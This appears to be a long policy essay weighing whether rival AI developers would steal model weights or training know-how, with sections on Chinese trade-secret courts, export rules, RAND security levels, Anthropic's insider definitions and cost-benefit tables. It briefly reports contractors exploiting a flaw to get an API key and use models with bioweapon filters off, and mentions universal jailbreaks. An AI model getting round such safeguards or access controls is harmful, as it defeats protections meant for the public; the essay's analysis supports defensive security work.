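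A close competitor has little reason to steal a model that is already on sale and use it in secret. Suppose the copy raises the rival's chance of leading by 2 percentage points, 30 percent of the company's value depends on leading, and 20 people must know about the theft, each with a 98 percent chance of staying silent. The chance of exposure is then 33 percent, and theft is worthwhile only if exposure would cost less than about 2 percent of the company's value, which a scandal could easily exceed. The rival could get much of the same benefit from its own model, from recruits or, at less legal risk, from distillation.

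The objection defeats the argument when an unreleased model is much better at research than anything the rival has and a small, trusted group can use it. In that case, a gain of 10 points and a 10 percent chance of exposure are plausible, and a rival that cared only about money might take the risk. It would still want the owner's know-how, and would probably take that too if it could.

The objection would be even stronger if executives believed the race was nearly over. Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound very rapidly as better models speed up the work of building their successors, and Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck slowing Anthropic's progress. An executive who expected the first company to automate AI research to stay ahead permanently would risk nearly all of the company's value for a few months' lead, and the prospect of a lawsuit three years later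 would barely affect the decision. The Anthropic employee who told Habryka that executives wouldn't agree to such a theft made an exception for AI far more advanced than that of November 2025. A year later, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

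## Which firms does the argument not cover?

The argument doesn't cover companies that exposure wouldn't hurt. Some AI companies have few customers, investors or assets that a court can reach, or have them only where a foreign owner of stolen weights would struggle to win a case. The argument also doesn't cover companies that can't afford to train a frontier model, because they have little use for know-how.

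Chinese developers are the most important test of the argument because they are the closest competitors outside the United States. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best proprietary models when Moonshot released its weights. American companies and officials have accused several Chinese developers of distillation, but nobody has publicly shown that any of them stole a competitor's weights. It remains an open question what would stop a Chinese developer that had the chance to steal them.

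### Suing a Chinese company in China

An American owner could sue under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which protects technical and business secrets, but reported success rates vary widely. In *Trade Secret Litigation in China*, Bailey, Hou and colleagues examined 105 decisions that China's senior courts issued between 2015 and March 2022, and found that the owner won 59 percent. Foreign-invested owners won nine of 12 cases, but with so few cases, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. Bailey and colleagues also warn that courts may be selective about which foreign-related cases they publish. At the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, owners won only about 15 percent of trade-secret cases between 2021 and October 2023, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025*.

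China's top court has since pushed the lower courts to protect owners better. China IPR's *Analyzing Trade Secret Protections* (2026) describes 11 published judgments out of 51 trade-secret cases that the court's intellectual property tribunal concluded in 2025. The tribunal reversed or substantially changed the lower court's decision in all 11. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that it raised the damages in four of them, by factors of nine to almost 30. But none of the 11 seems to have involved a foreign party, and no category covered theft by hacking. The court also left almost 80 percent of its judgments unpublished, so the 11 may be a better guide to what it wants from other judges than to what an owner can expect.

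Foreign owners do sometimes win in Chinese courts. *China's IP courts* (Cui and Wu, 2026) describes a New Zealand company that sued a former employee and his new Chinese employer over a method of producing an enzyme. The top court held that a combination of many specific settings could be a trade secret even though some of the settings were public. An AI developer could argue the same about a training recipe, many of whose ingredients appear in published papers.

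The New Zealand company received 1.8 million yuan, or about $266,000. In the decisions that Bailey and colleagues studied, the median award was 210,000 yuan, roughly $31,000, and the largest was about $23 million. The typical award would be trivial to a company that could earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a stolen model. Such a company would have more reason to fear an injunction. Cohen (2026), in *Practical Proposals to Address Intellectual Property Misappropriation from China*, told a Senate committee that Chinese courts grant injunctions widely and often decide cases within six months. The drug company Eli Lilly obtained a preliminary injunction in Shanghai as early as 2013.

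The owner would first have to prove its case. The US Trade Representative's *2026 Special 301 Report*, which grades other countries' protection of intellectual property, says that owners in China face heavy demands for evidence and get little discovery. The report relies on complaints from American industry, but Bailey and colleagues also found that most losing owners had failed to show exactly what their secret was or how they had protected it. An owner with a strong initial case can ask the court to make the defendant prove its innocence. Owners won all 12 cases in which the courts explicitly did this. Matching secret triggers might give an AI developer a strong enough initial case, but it would have no such evidence if the Chinese company kept the model private.

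None of these cases pitted a foreign company against a Chinese AI champion. Cohen, who generally thinks Americans underrate and underuse Chinese courts, says that the judges are not truly independent and that foreign companies in sensitive sectors may face discrimination. A US judgment may not help either, since Winston & Strawn's *China Trade Secret Ruling Shows US Cos. Path to Protection* calls enforcing foreign judgments in China a major concern. The premise that a company faces ruinous loss if the weights it stole are recognized is therefore weak for a Chinese company that does nearly all its business at home.

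Some countries are more permissive of trade secret theft than China. USTR reports that India has no civil or criminal law specifically on trade secrets. In Russia, a trade secret owner must give a month's notice before suing, which gives the defendant time to sell its assets, and a 2024 decree created a procedure for seizing Americans' property, including intellectual property. But no Russian company competes at the frontier of AI, and an Indian company with American customers would still have to worry about American courts.

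### When a government is involved

A government can protect a company by declining to enforce a foreigner's rights against it. The company still decides what to steal, and it still wants to make money. The argument changes more when a government directs the theft, because the government may want the model for its armed forces or intelligence services and have no interest in selling access. It can also run the kind of operation that RAND places at OC4 or OC5, which may be able to steal even well-guarded weights.

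In 2018 USTR found that China had conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to get their intellectual property. This was one government's finding about a competitor, and it concerned industry in general. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that Beijing would find unreleased models especially attractive. It suggests that Chinese companies could distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, but doesn't show that anyone has done so.

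State involvement may make open deployment less likely. Banerjee thinks a state would avoid publishing a stolen American model because of the diplomatic damage, and that developers would tighten their security once they learned of the theft. An intelligence agency that wanted to steal the next model too would be reluctant to give this one to a company that publishes its weights. It might instead let a few trusted researchers use the model.

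Governments also want know-how. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage over documents about chips and software, and Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese company could offer a researcher $100 million to move. A state with enough resources could pursue both know-how and model weights.

### What a Chinese developer could still lose

Many Chinese developers want foreign customers, and those customers have reason to fear American law. Cursor, for example, built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi. If the owner of a stolen model warned a company like Cursor that it was using that model, the company would have to stop or risk being sued. American cloud providers that host Chinese open-weight models would be in the same position.

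American courts can also reach a Chinese company that does some business in the United States. ILN IP Insider notes that exhibiting at American trade shows or hiring people who used to work in the United States may be enough. The best-known example is Motorola's case against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Hytera had recruited engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought source code and thousands of documents with them. In 2020 a jury in Chicago awarded Motorola about $765 million, which the judge later reduced. In 2024 the court briefly banned Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world because it had violated the court's orders by pursuing a related lawsuit in China.

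Motorola's case against Hytera is a warning to Chinese companies with foreign sales, but it took years, and a stolen AI model would have lost most of its value long before a verdict. The case also involved know-how, and Motorola could prove its claim only because the engineers had taken files.

A company with foreign investors has more to lose from an accusation of theft. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so a well-supported accusation could cut their value within hours, whatever a mainland court eventually decided. A company that relies on state funds or private Chinese investors would be much less exposed.

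The American government can sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from serious trade-secret theft, without going to court, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. But it first used this power only in February 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions and export controls also deter a company less once the government has imposed them, because a company that has already lost access to American chips no longer risks losing it by stealing a model.

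Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a developer whose model was stolen could compare the published weights directly with its own. Outside researchers could also notice odd behaviour and alert the developer. A company that publishes its weights may be harder to punish than an American rival that only sells access, but it is easier to catch, unless it publishes only a separate model trained on the stolen model's outputs.

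A Chinese company's own researchers might object too. They have reputations abroad, and many could find another job. During the dispute over Huawei's Pangu models, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on them accused colleagues of passing off other companies' work as their own. Nobody has confirmed the account, but it suggests that a Chinese company can't count on its staff to keep quiet.

These risks matter most to the developers that compete abroad. For them, as for an American rival, openly deploying stolen weights would probably not be worthwhile. The risks deter secret use much less, because they take effect only if someone finds out.

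### How a shortage of chips changes the choice

For a company that is short of chips, a stolen model would replace a training run it doesn't have the chips to do, while better methods would let it do more with the chips it has. Which is worth more depends on how severe the shortage is.

On 19 November 2026 a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. Until then, a Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already exceeded that amount have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

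Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company expects this to stretch to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power completely. If chips were the only constraint, a doubled interval would mean that Moonshot had about half the computing power it needed. Ho and colleagues estimated that improvements in training methods halve the computation required about every 8.4 months. Learning all the methods of a developer 8.4 months ahead would therefore roughly restore Moonshot's old schedule. Those methods would also help with every later model, while a stolen model would fill only one gap between releases.

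This is a simple calculation, and some methods designed for much larger training runs might not suit Moonshot. Chinese companies have also become good at saving computation themselves. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (weights), match models with two to three trillion.

The choice between know-how and weights looks different for a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power. Even if it learned all of the leader's methods, it would still be training at a tenth of the scale. Stealing the weights would immediately give it the result of the leader's full-scale training run.

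A firm that stole a model's weights would still have to run the model. Suppose the model has three trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. The weights alone would then take up three terabytes, which would fill 22 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. In practice, one copy might need four servers with eight chips each, or 32 chips. The new rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed on which an H200 rates about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, enough to run 23 copies.

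Twenty-three copies could write a lot of training data or help a research team, but they couldn't serve a large market. A company could spread copies over several data centres, each below the threshold, whereas the chips in a big training run have to work closely together. The rule therefore restricts training much more than it restricts the private use of a finished model. If a shortage of chips keeps a company from serving many customers, it has to profit from a stolen model in other ways, so the premise that profit comes mainly from open deployment is less likely to hold.

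The chip shortage is only partial. Since January 2026, the American government has considered applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that an American official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the accusation is right, firms can evade the export controls.

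Chip scarcity makes know-how the better target for a developer that can still train large models but cannot waste training runs. It makes weights the better target if the developer has fallen too far behind to train a comparable model, has at least a few hundred chips to run the stolen one, and can keep it private. The new rule and the blocks on distillation together probably make stolen weights more valuable to Chinese companies than they were a year ago. The rule also abolished a special export-control category for AI model weights, though the government had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that category.

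### A company about to fail

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so one that expects to go bankrupt has little to fear from damages. Suppose an AI company has a 10 percent chance of surviving the year. With a stolen model, it could win enough customers to raise that to 40 percent if nobody found out, but exposure would certainly destroy it. Its chance of surviving after the theft is therefore 40 percent multiplied by the chance of staying undetected. The theft improves its chance of survival if the risk of exposure is below 75 percent.

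Such a company would also prefer the weights to know-how, because it needs something to sell within weeks and may not have the money for another training run. This is the clearest case in which a company within reach of American courts might openly deploy a stolen model.

A struggling AI company's executives would still risk prison for stealing weights, however, and they could find other jobs if the company failed honestly. Many struggling AI companies hope a larger one will buy them, and a buyer's lawyers and engineers would ask how the company had trained its best model. Its employees would also be looking for new jobs, some with competitors, and would have little reason to protect the company.

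### Selling where the owner isn't looking

A company that sells only in its own country is harder to test. The owner may not know that the service exists, and may need a local telephone number or identity document to open an account. But Chinese companies got access to Claude through resellers, and an American owner could use a local agent in the same way. Whether the owner could then act on what it found depends on the country. A German or Japanese company would face courts that enforce trade secrets, so the argument still covers it fairly well.

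Selling under another brand hides the model better. A rival could put a stolen model behind an insurance company's chatbot or supply it to a software company that gave it a new name. The owner can't test every product that contains a language model, and a narrow product might refuse to answer an unusual prompt. But the rival would earn less because it couldn't advertise the model's quality, and each business partner could make a mistake like Cursor's forgotten label.

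### Buying from a broker

A company could buy stolen weights from a broker without ever meeting the thief. In the case that led to the first sanctions under the 2023 law, an Australian named Peter Williams pleaded guilty to stealing hacking tools from an American company and selling them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker (IANS, *US sanctions Russian exploit broker in cyber theft case*, 2026). The US Treasury alleges that Operation Zero resold them to at least one unauthorised user (Baker McKenzie, *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*). The case did not involve AI models, but the same people could sell weights.

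Stolen weights would be easier for a broker to sell than know-how. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they know it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A broker selling a secret training method has this problem, but one selling a stolen model can let the buyer ask it questions for an hour and hand over the file after payment. The premise that know-how is easier to get than weights may therefore be false for firms that buy from brokers.

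The buyer could claim it thought it was licensing a model from an obscure developer. This excuse might work for a small software company, but hardly for a frontier developer. Once the owner sends the buyer evidence that the model is stolen, the buyer can't claim ignorance about anything it does afterwards.

A buyer also has to trust a criminal broker. The broker could sell the same file to others, which would make it less valuable and easier to discover, or threaten to reveal the sale. If the police caught the broker, its records could identify every customer.

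### Where each premise holds

Some companies belong in more than one row. For example, a Chinese developer that was short of chips and close to failing would combine the weaknesses of three rows.

| Type of company | Profit comes mainly from open deployment | The owner would recognise the model | Recognition would be ruinous | Know-how is safer to use and reusable | Know-how is easier to get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
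| Home courts won't help a foreign owner | Partly | Yes, if it publishes weights or sells abroad | Only if it depends on foreign business | Yes | Yes |
| Protected by its government | Partly | Yes, if it publishes weights or sells abroad | Only through sanctions or lost foreign business | Yes | Yes |
| Directed by its government | No | Rarely, since it can keep the model private | No | Yes, if it has the chips to train | Less clearly, since a state may reach both |
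| Close to failing | Yes | Yes | Not for the company, but executives risk prison | No, it may never train another model | Doubtful, since it struggles to recruit |
| Sells only at home | Yes | Partly | Depends on its home courts | Yes | Yes |
| Sells under another brand | Yes | Partly | Yes, if courts can reach it | Yes | Yes |
| Buys weights from a broker | Partly | Yes, if it sells access | Less so until the owner warns it | Yes, if it can train models | No |
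| Very short of chips | No | Rarely, if it keeps the model private | Depends on where it does business | Only partly, since it can't train at full scale | Yes |

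## How should an AI developer defend against rivals?

A *threat model* is a defender's written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which of them the defender plans to stop. If rivals mostly want know-how, the developer's threat model needs to specify which asset each attacker is after, because a measure that keeps criminals away from the weights may not stop an engineer from taking know-how to a new employer.

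An American competitor is most likely to want the developer's training methods, experiment records and roadmap. It has good reason to take the weights only if the developer has an unreleased model that is much better at research than the competitor's own. A state may want both know-how and weights. Criminals, terrorists and companies close to failing would mainly want the weights, which they can use or sell without a research staff.

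### What developers have promised

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to protect its model weights from rivals, but this promise did not cover know-how. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For models that needed the ASL-3 protections in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the list of attackers, which included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, Anthropic's own employees and corporate espionage teams.

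Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 standard to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes security aimed mainly at attackers without state backing. The measures include limits on how fast data can leave the servers and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

Some of Anthropic's other plans would also protect know-how. Its policy web page (Anthropic, 2026) has a non-binding list from October 2024 that includes clearance levels for access to training techniques, monitoring of access to "high value IP", and regular sweeps for hidden surveillance devices. A sweep might have found the recorder behind OpenAI's television sooner.

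Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July, no longer contains a list of attackers. It calls for developers to make a strong argument that theft of their weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's fourth level, strong enough to withstand the most capable plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Presumably this is because a competitor with equally good safeguards could steal a model without making it more dangerous to the public, although the theft would still cost the owner money.

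These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still aims to protect its weights against most attackers but says it can't guarantee any particular level of effectiveness. The current policy therefore promises less protection against rivals than version 2.2 did. It treats protecting know-how mainly as a reason to keep details out of published risk reports. Anthropic also now guarantees the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

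The other two large developers have also concentrated on dangerous models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger security for models that reached its "High" level of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework originally had its own security scale from 0 to 4, and according to Situational Awareness, the company admitted in 2024 to being at level 0. By 2025 the framework instead recommended RAND levels that rose with a model's capabilities. Both frameworks were mainly meant to stop people from stealing dangerous models, so competitors seeking training methods were a side issue.

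Developers have a good reason to make public promises about securing weights first. A stolen model may harm people who have no say in the company's security, whereas losing a training method mostly hurts the company, which has reason to protect it even without a public commitment.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

In 2025, Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated ones, and people disagreed about whom the exclusion covered. The policy defined a basic insider as someone without access to the systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who had such access or could request it for a limited time.

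Anthropic explains this exclusion in the policy's change log. The chemical and biological threats it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to lead to this. Few employees could steal a model, so they did not change the risk much.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres and also compete with Anthropic. Habryka read "insiders" in Anthropic's policy as its employees or, at most, its contractors. On this reading, a team at one of these companies that took the weights on an executive's orders would count as a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against. He objected that a broader reading would let Anthropic send unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive without breaching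 its policy.

An Anthropic employee replied that anyone with authorised access to the weights is an insider, whoever employs them, and cited a US government page on insider threats. The employee argued that insiders are hard to stop for similar reasons wherever they work, and that the companies have their own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. The employee was mostly worried about terrorists at that stage of AI, and didn't think theft by a host would add much to that risk.

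Habryka estimated that the employee's definition excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100 to be excluded. He accepted that Anthropic might reasonably choose not to defend against major American competitors, but he wanted Anthropic to state this in the policy. The employee agreed to push for clearer wording.

Habryka's reading fits the text better. Under the employee's reading, the policy would have covered espionage by companies that had no access to Claude's weights but excluded the three competitors that did. But the employee was right that ordinary security can't do much against somebody who controls the machine. The current policy has dropped the disputed list, but a developer whose models run on a competitor's machines still has to deal with that risk.

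*Confidential computing*, one possible solution, uses features of the chip to keep data encrypted in memory, so that the machine's owner can't simply read it. Brundage wrote in 2025 that many experts considered it a key part of protecting weights, but that the available versions did not scale to full-sized models and had not been tested enough against serious attackers. He wanted governments to help pay for its development. Until it works reliably, a developer has to rely on its contract with the host, access logs and the host's fear of losing its other customers.

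### Two scales for two kinds of asset

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels for model weights, and its 2026 report added five for algorithmic insights. A developer at a given level should be able to stop attackers of the matching operational capacity (OC). Level 3 on either scale is meant to stop OC3 attackers, who include industrial espionage organisations and insiders.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that a developer first reach a suitable security level for its model weights and then add measures to protect insights, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The measures for weights and insights are almost the same at level 1 but differ more at higher levels.

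A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. If rivals would target know-how instead, that company's insight protection is one level too low to stop industrial espionage. Level 4 for weights and level 3 for insights would better suit a developer that fears both states and competitors.

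Protecting weights is simpler because there are few places to guard. At level 2 and above on RAND's scale, a developer keeps the weights only on servers, not laptops, which removes many ways of attacking them. Brundage compares the ideal arrangement to a vault. Several people would have to approve any transfer, and equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only expected kinds of traffic.

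Suppose a thief can smuggle one gigabyte a day past such a system. A three-terabyte model would take more than eight years to steal. Compressing it tenfold would cut that to ten months, by which time the model would probably be out of date. A five-kilobyte note describing a new training method would take less than half a second.

### What level 3 means for researchers

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 for insights also follows the rules for levels 1 and 2. Level 2 includes structured procedures for people who leave, training in how to avoid revealing secrets, and an informal rule that teams share sensitive research only with those who need it.

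At level 3 the company turns the informal rule into a system. It sorts information by sensitivity, labels documents and tracks them. It divides research into *compartments*, each with a list of authorised people, its own confidentiality agreement and often a code name. Software enforces the lists and monitors for information moving between compartments.

Much of level 3 concerns the company's own staff. The company screens new employees, spot-checks existing ones, and uses software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags deviations. Researchers can't work on personal devices or plug in external storage. Other software scans for confidential files leaving the company and restricts copying and screenshots.

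These measures fit the known cases fairly well. Software that looks for unusual copying could have caught Ding's transfers to a personal account, and Li's uploads if xAI's version of events is right. Level 3 offers less protection against a hidden recorder, because checks for unauthorised connected devices start at level 4. Even those checks might miss a recorder that stores everything offline.

No level-3 measure can erase what people remember. An engineer like Daniel passes every check on his last day because he takes only what he remembers. Compartments help by limiting how much he learns before then.

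Nevo calculates how dividing a training recipe among staff reduces the chance that all of it leaks. If 200 engineers know the complete recipe and the company is 98 percent sure that each of them won't leak it, the chance that the whole recipe leaks is about 98 percent. If the company instead splits the recipe into four parts and teaches each part to a different group of 50, the chance that at least one part leaks is still about 98 percent, but the chance that all four leak is only about 16 percent.

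Compartmentalizing know-how makes each leak less complete, though it doesn't make people more discreet. It helps most with a long recipe whose parts depend on one another. It does little to protect an idea that fits in one sentence, like Chinchilla's main result, because every group that uses the idea has to know it.

Level 3 would also help in court. Labels, access lists and signed agreements help an owner identify its secret and prove that it protected that secret, and logs can show what a departing engineer copied.

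### Weights first or secrets first?

Brundage would protect model weights first because of the cost of protecting most algorithmic secrets, though he accepts that some are worth guarding for a while. He adds that a secret becomes valuable only when someone uses it to make better weights or use existing ones more effectively, and that this requires computing hardware, which is relatively easy to govern.

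In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner took the opposite view, arguing that secrets needed the strongest protection years before weights did. He thought developers were already discovering the methods behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most human intellectual work, while the weights worth stealing did not yet exist. He still wanted work on weight security to begin immediately, because new hardware and data-centre designs would take years.

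A third proposal ties the order of protections to what AI can do. In a forum discussion about safety plans, one participant wanted weights secured against theft by states once AI made research ten times as fast, and algorithmic secrets secured to the same level soon afterwards. Another replied that no measures could reliably protect a file in daily use against a determined state for two years, and that companies would never accept the isolation required.

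Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about what would happen next. Aschenbrenner's order, securing secrets first and weights later, made sense if the decisive discoveries were about to happen and the decisive models were years away. Two years later, some internal models are already valuable for research, so the case for waiting to secure weights is much weaker. He is still right about protecting secrets, since a method leaked today could improve a competitor's models for years.

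All of them were also concerned mainly with states. A developer can get by with weaker defenses against a rival company, which has less money than a state and more to fear from the courts. The developer also doesn't need to keep a method secret forever. If competitors would discover it independently in six months, keeping it secret until then provides nearly all the benefit.

### What secrecy costs research

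Security can slow research because people wait for approvals, can't see results from other teams that would help them, and have fewer colleagues who can spot their mistakes. Safety research may suffer especially, because much of it consists of experiments on the newest models, which a secure company lets fewer people use.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI already had restrictions of this kind and tightened them after DeepSeek released a competing model that January. Earlier, while developing o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI required employees to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also isolated some systems from the internet and required fingerprint scans to enter certain rooms. The report shows that a leading developer thought secrecy was worth some inconvenience, but it gives no figure for lost productivity.

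Anthropic has tried to find out how practical the strictest security measures would be. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to build a small-scale version of the company's key systems under extreme security, including isolated networks and limited remote connections. In May 2026, after early discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test the effect on productivity. Anthropic hasn't published the result, but it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon and has begun to introduce some of the controls.

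Other fields have better measurements. The economist Heidi Williams studied human genes that the company Celera had sequenced first and made available only under restrictive terms. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 percent. This is good evidence that restricted access can slow science. The loss inside an AI company should be smaller, because a researcher there can usually ask for access, while outsiders faced Celera's fees and contracts.

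The 20 experts RAND consulted agreed that compartments were essential for protecting insights, and they largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. They disagreed sharply about measures that would greatly reduce productivity. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both sides mostly accepted that strong security was needed and that it would reduce productivity, but they differed over whether the benefit was worth it for a particular company. Intelligence specialists mostly favoured physical measures such as soundproofed rooms, while some cybersecurity specialists were doubtful.

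A rough test is to compare time lost with time denied to competitors. If security slows a developer's research by a share f, the developer loses 12f months of progress a year. To improve its lead, it must deny its closest rival more than that:

| Slowdown | Progress lost in a year | What the security must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 week | Deny the rival more than a week of progress |
| 10% | 1.2 months | Deny the rival more than 1.2 months |
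| 50% | 6 months | Deny the rival more than 6 months |

Brundage uses a 50 percent slowdown as an example of security no company could accept, and the table supports this. He wrote that no developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so losing six months would erase the lead the security was meant to protect. A 2 percent slowdown, about a week a year, is much easier to justify because one good stolen method could save a rival more time than that.

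Aschenbrenner argued that even a 10 percent slowdown was worth it for the country. A company that accepted the slowdown alone might lose ground to its competitors, but if every American company accepted it, the United States would keep nearly all of its pace and stop giving its discoveries away. This is a good argument for a common standard against foreign espionage, but a weaker one for protecting American companies from each other, because a method that leaks between them doesn't reduce the country's lead and may increase it. A developer that wants protection from domestic rivals has to justify the cost by the benefit to its own profits.

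Levels 1 and 2 clearly pass this test, since RAND expects them to impose little burden. Level 3 probably passes for the most valuable research, though its restrictions become noticeable. Few developers could justify Levels 4 and 5 by the threat from rivals alone. Level 4 adds strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships and review of social media posts, and Level 5 bans remote work on insights and includes living quarters on site.

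### Why weights still need the stronger defence

Model weights need strong protection even if rivals would leave them alone, because states, criminals and some insiders still want them. Security that stops a state will usually stop a company too, so whether rivals would try to steal the weights hardly affects how strong the security should be.

A stolen model can also do more damage than a stolen method. A thief can remove the model's safeguards and use it immediately, while a method is useful only to someone who can apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that techniques applied after pretraining can be an exception, because they can be cheap and simple enough that a leaked one might let a small group make a public model more dangerous. A developer should therefore protect that kind of know-how for the public's sake as well as its own.

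People can also misuse a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off this access the day it learned of it. A rival that Anthropic had barred from its API could find such a key useful, and would face less legal risk than if it used stolen weights.

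### Three attackers and three assets

An invented example shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a developer faces a rival, a state and a criminal group. Each might take its weights, its training methods or its roadmap. For each combination, the developer estimates the chance of a successful theft this year and multiplies it by the harm, including harm to the public:

| Attacker | Weights | Training methods | Roadmap |
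|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million | 20% × $500 million = $100 million | 20% × $100 million = $20 million |
| State | 5% × $10 billion = $500 million | 20% × $1 billion = $200 million | 5% × $100 million = $5 million |
| Criminal group | 1% × $20 billion = $200 million | 2% × $100 million = $2 million | 2% × $50 million = $1 million |

The developer is considering four measures. A vault for the weights would stop 90 percent of thefts by rivals and criminals and half of those by states. Compartments and staff monitoring would halve the losses of methods and roadmaps. Better procedures for departing staff and a ban on personal devices would prevent a quarter of the remaining losses to rivals. A ban on remote work and travel would then halve the remaining losses of know-how.

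The last column is based on the assumptions that any theft of weights costs the developer $1 billion, that the public bears the rest of the harm, and that the developer bears all the harm from lost know-how.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented, all attackers | Harm prevented, rivals only | Developer's own losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault for the weights | $150 million | $435 million | $5 million | $39 million |
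| Compartments and staff monitoring | $40 million | $164 million | $60 million | $164 million |
| Leaver procedures, no personal devices | $10 million | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| No remote work or travel | $500 million | $75 million | $23 million | $75 million |

The developer should adopt the first three measures and reject the fourth. If it had only rivals to fear, it would skip the vault and spend $50 million on protecting know-how. With all three attackers, the vault prevents the most harm, and only about 1 percent of that harm would come from rivals. If rivals do prefer know-how, that is a reason to add the second and third measures, but almost no reason to weaken the first.

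Securing model weights would cost a developer more than it saved if the developer counted only its own losses. A company that cared only about profit would protect its methods and leave the public exposed to the risks of stolen weights, so governments and customers have reason to insist on weight security.

The numbers change for an unreleased model that could speed up a rival's research. Suppose the rival has a 5 percent chance of stealing it and the loss would be $10 billion. The expected loss is then $500 million, and the vault would prevent $450 million of it. That is three times the vault's cost, so the threat from rivals alone would justify it. The developer should therefore treat a large competitor as a serious threat to the weights and be very reluctant to run the model on that competitor's machines.
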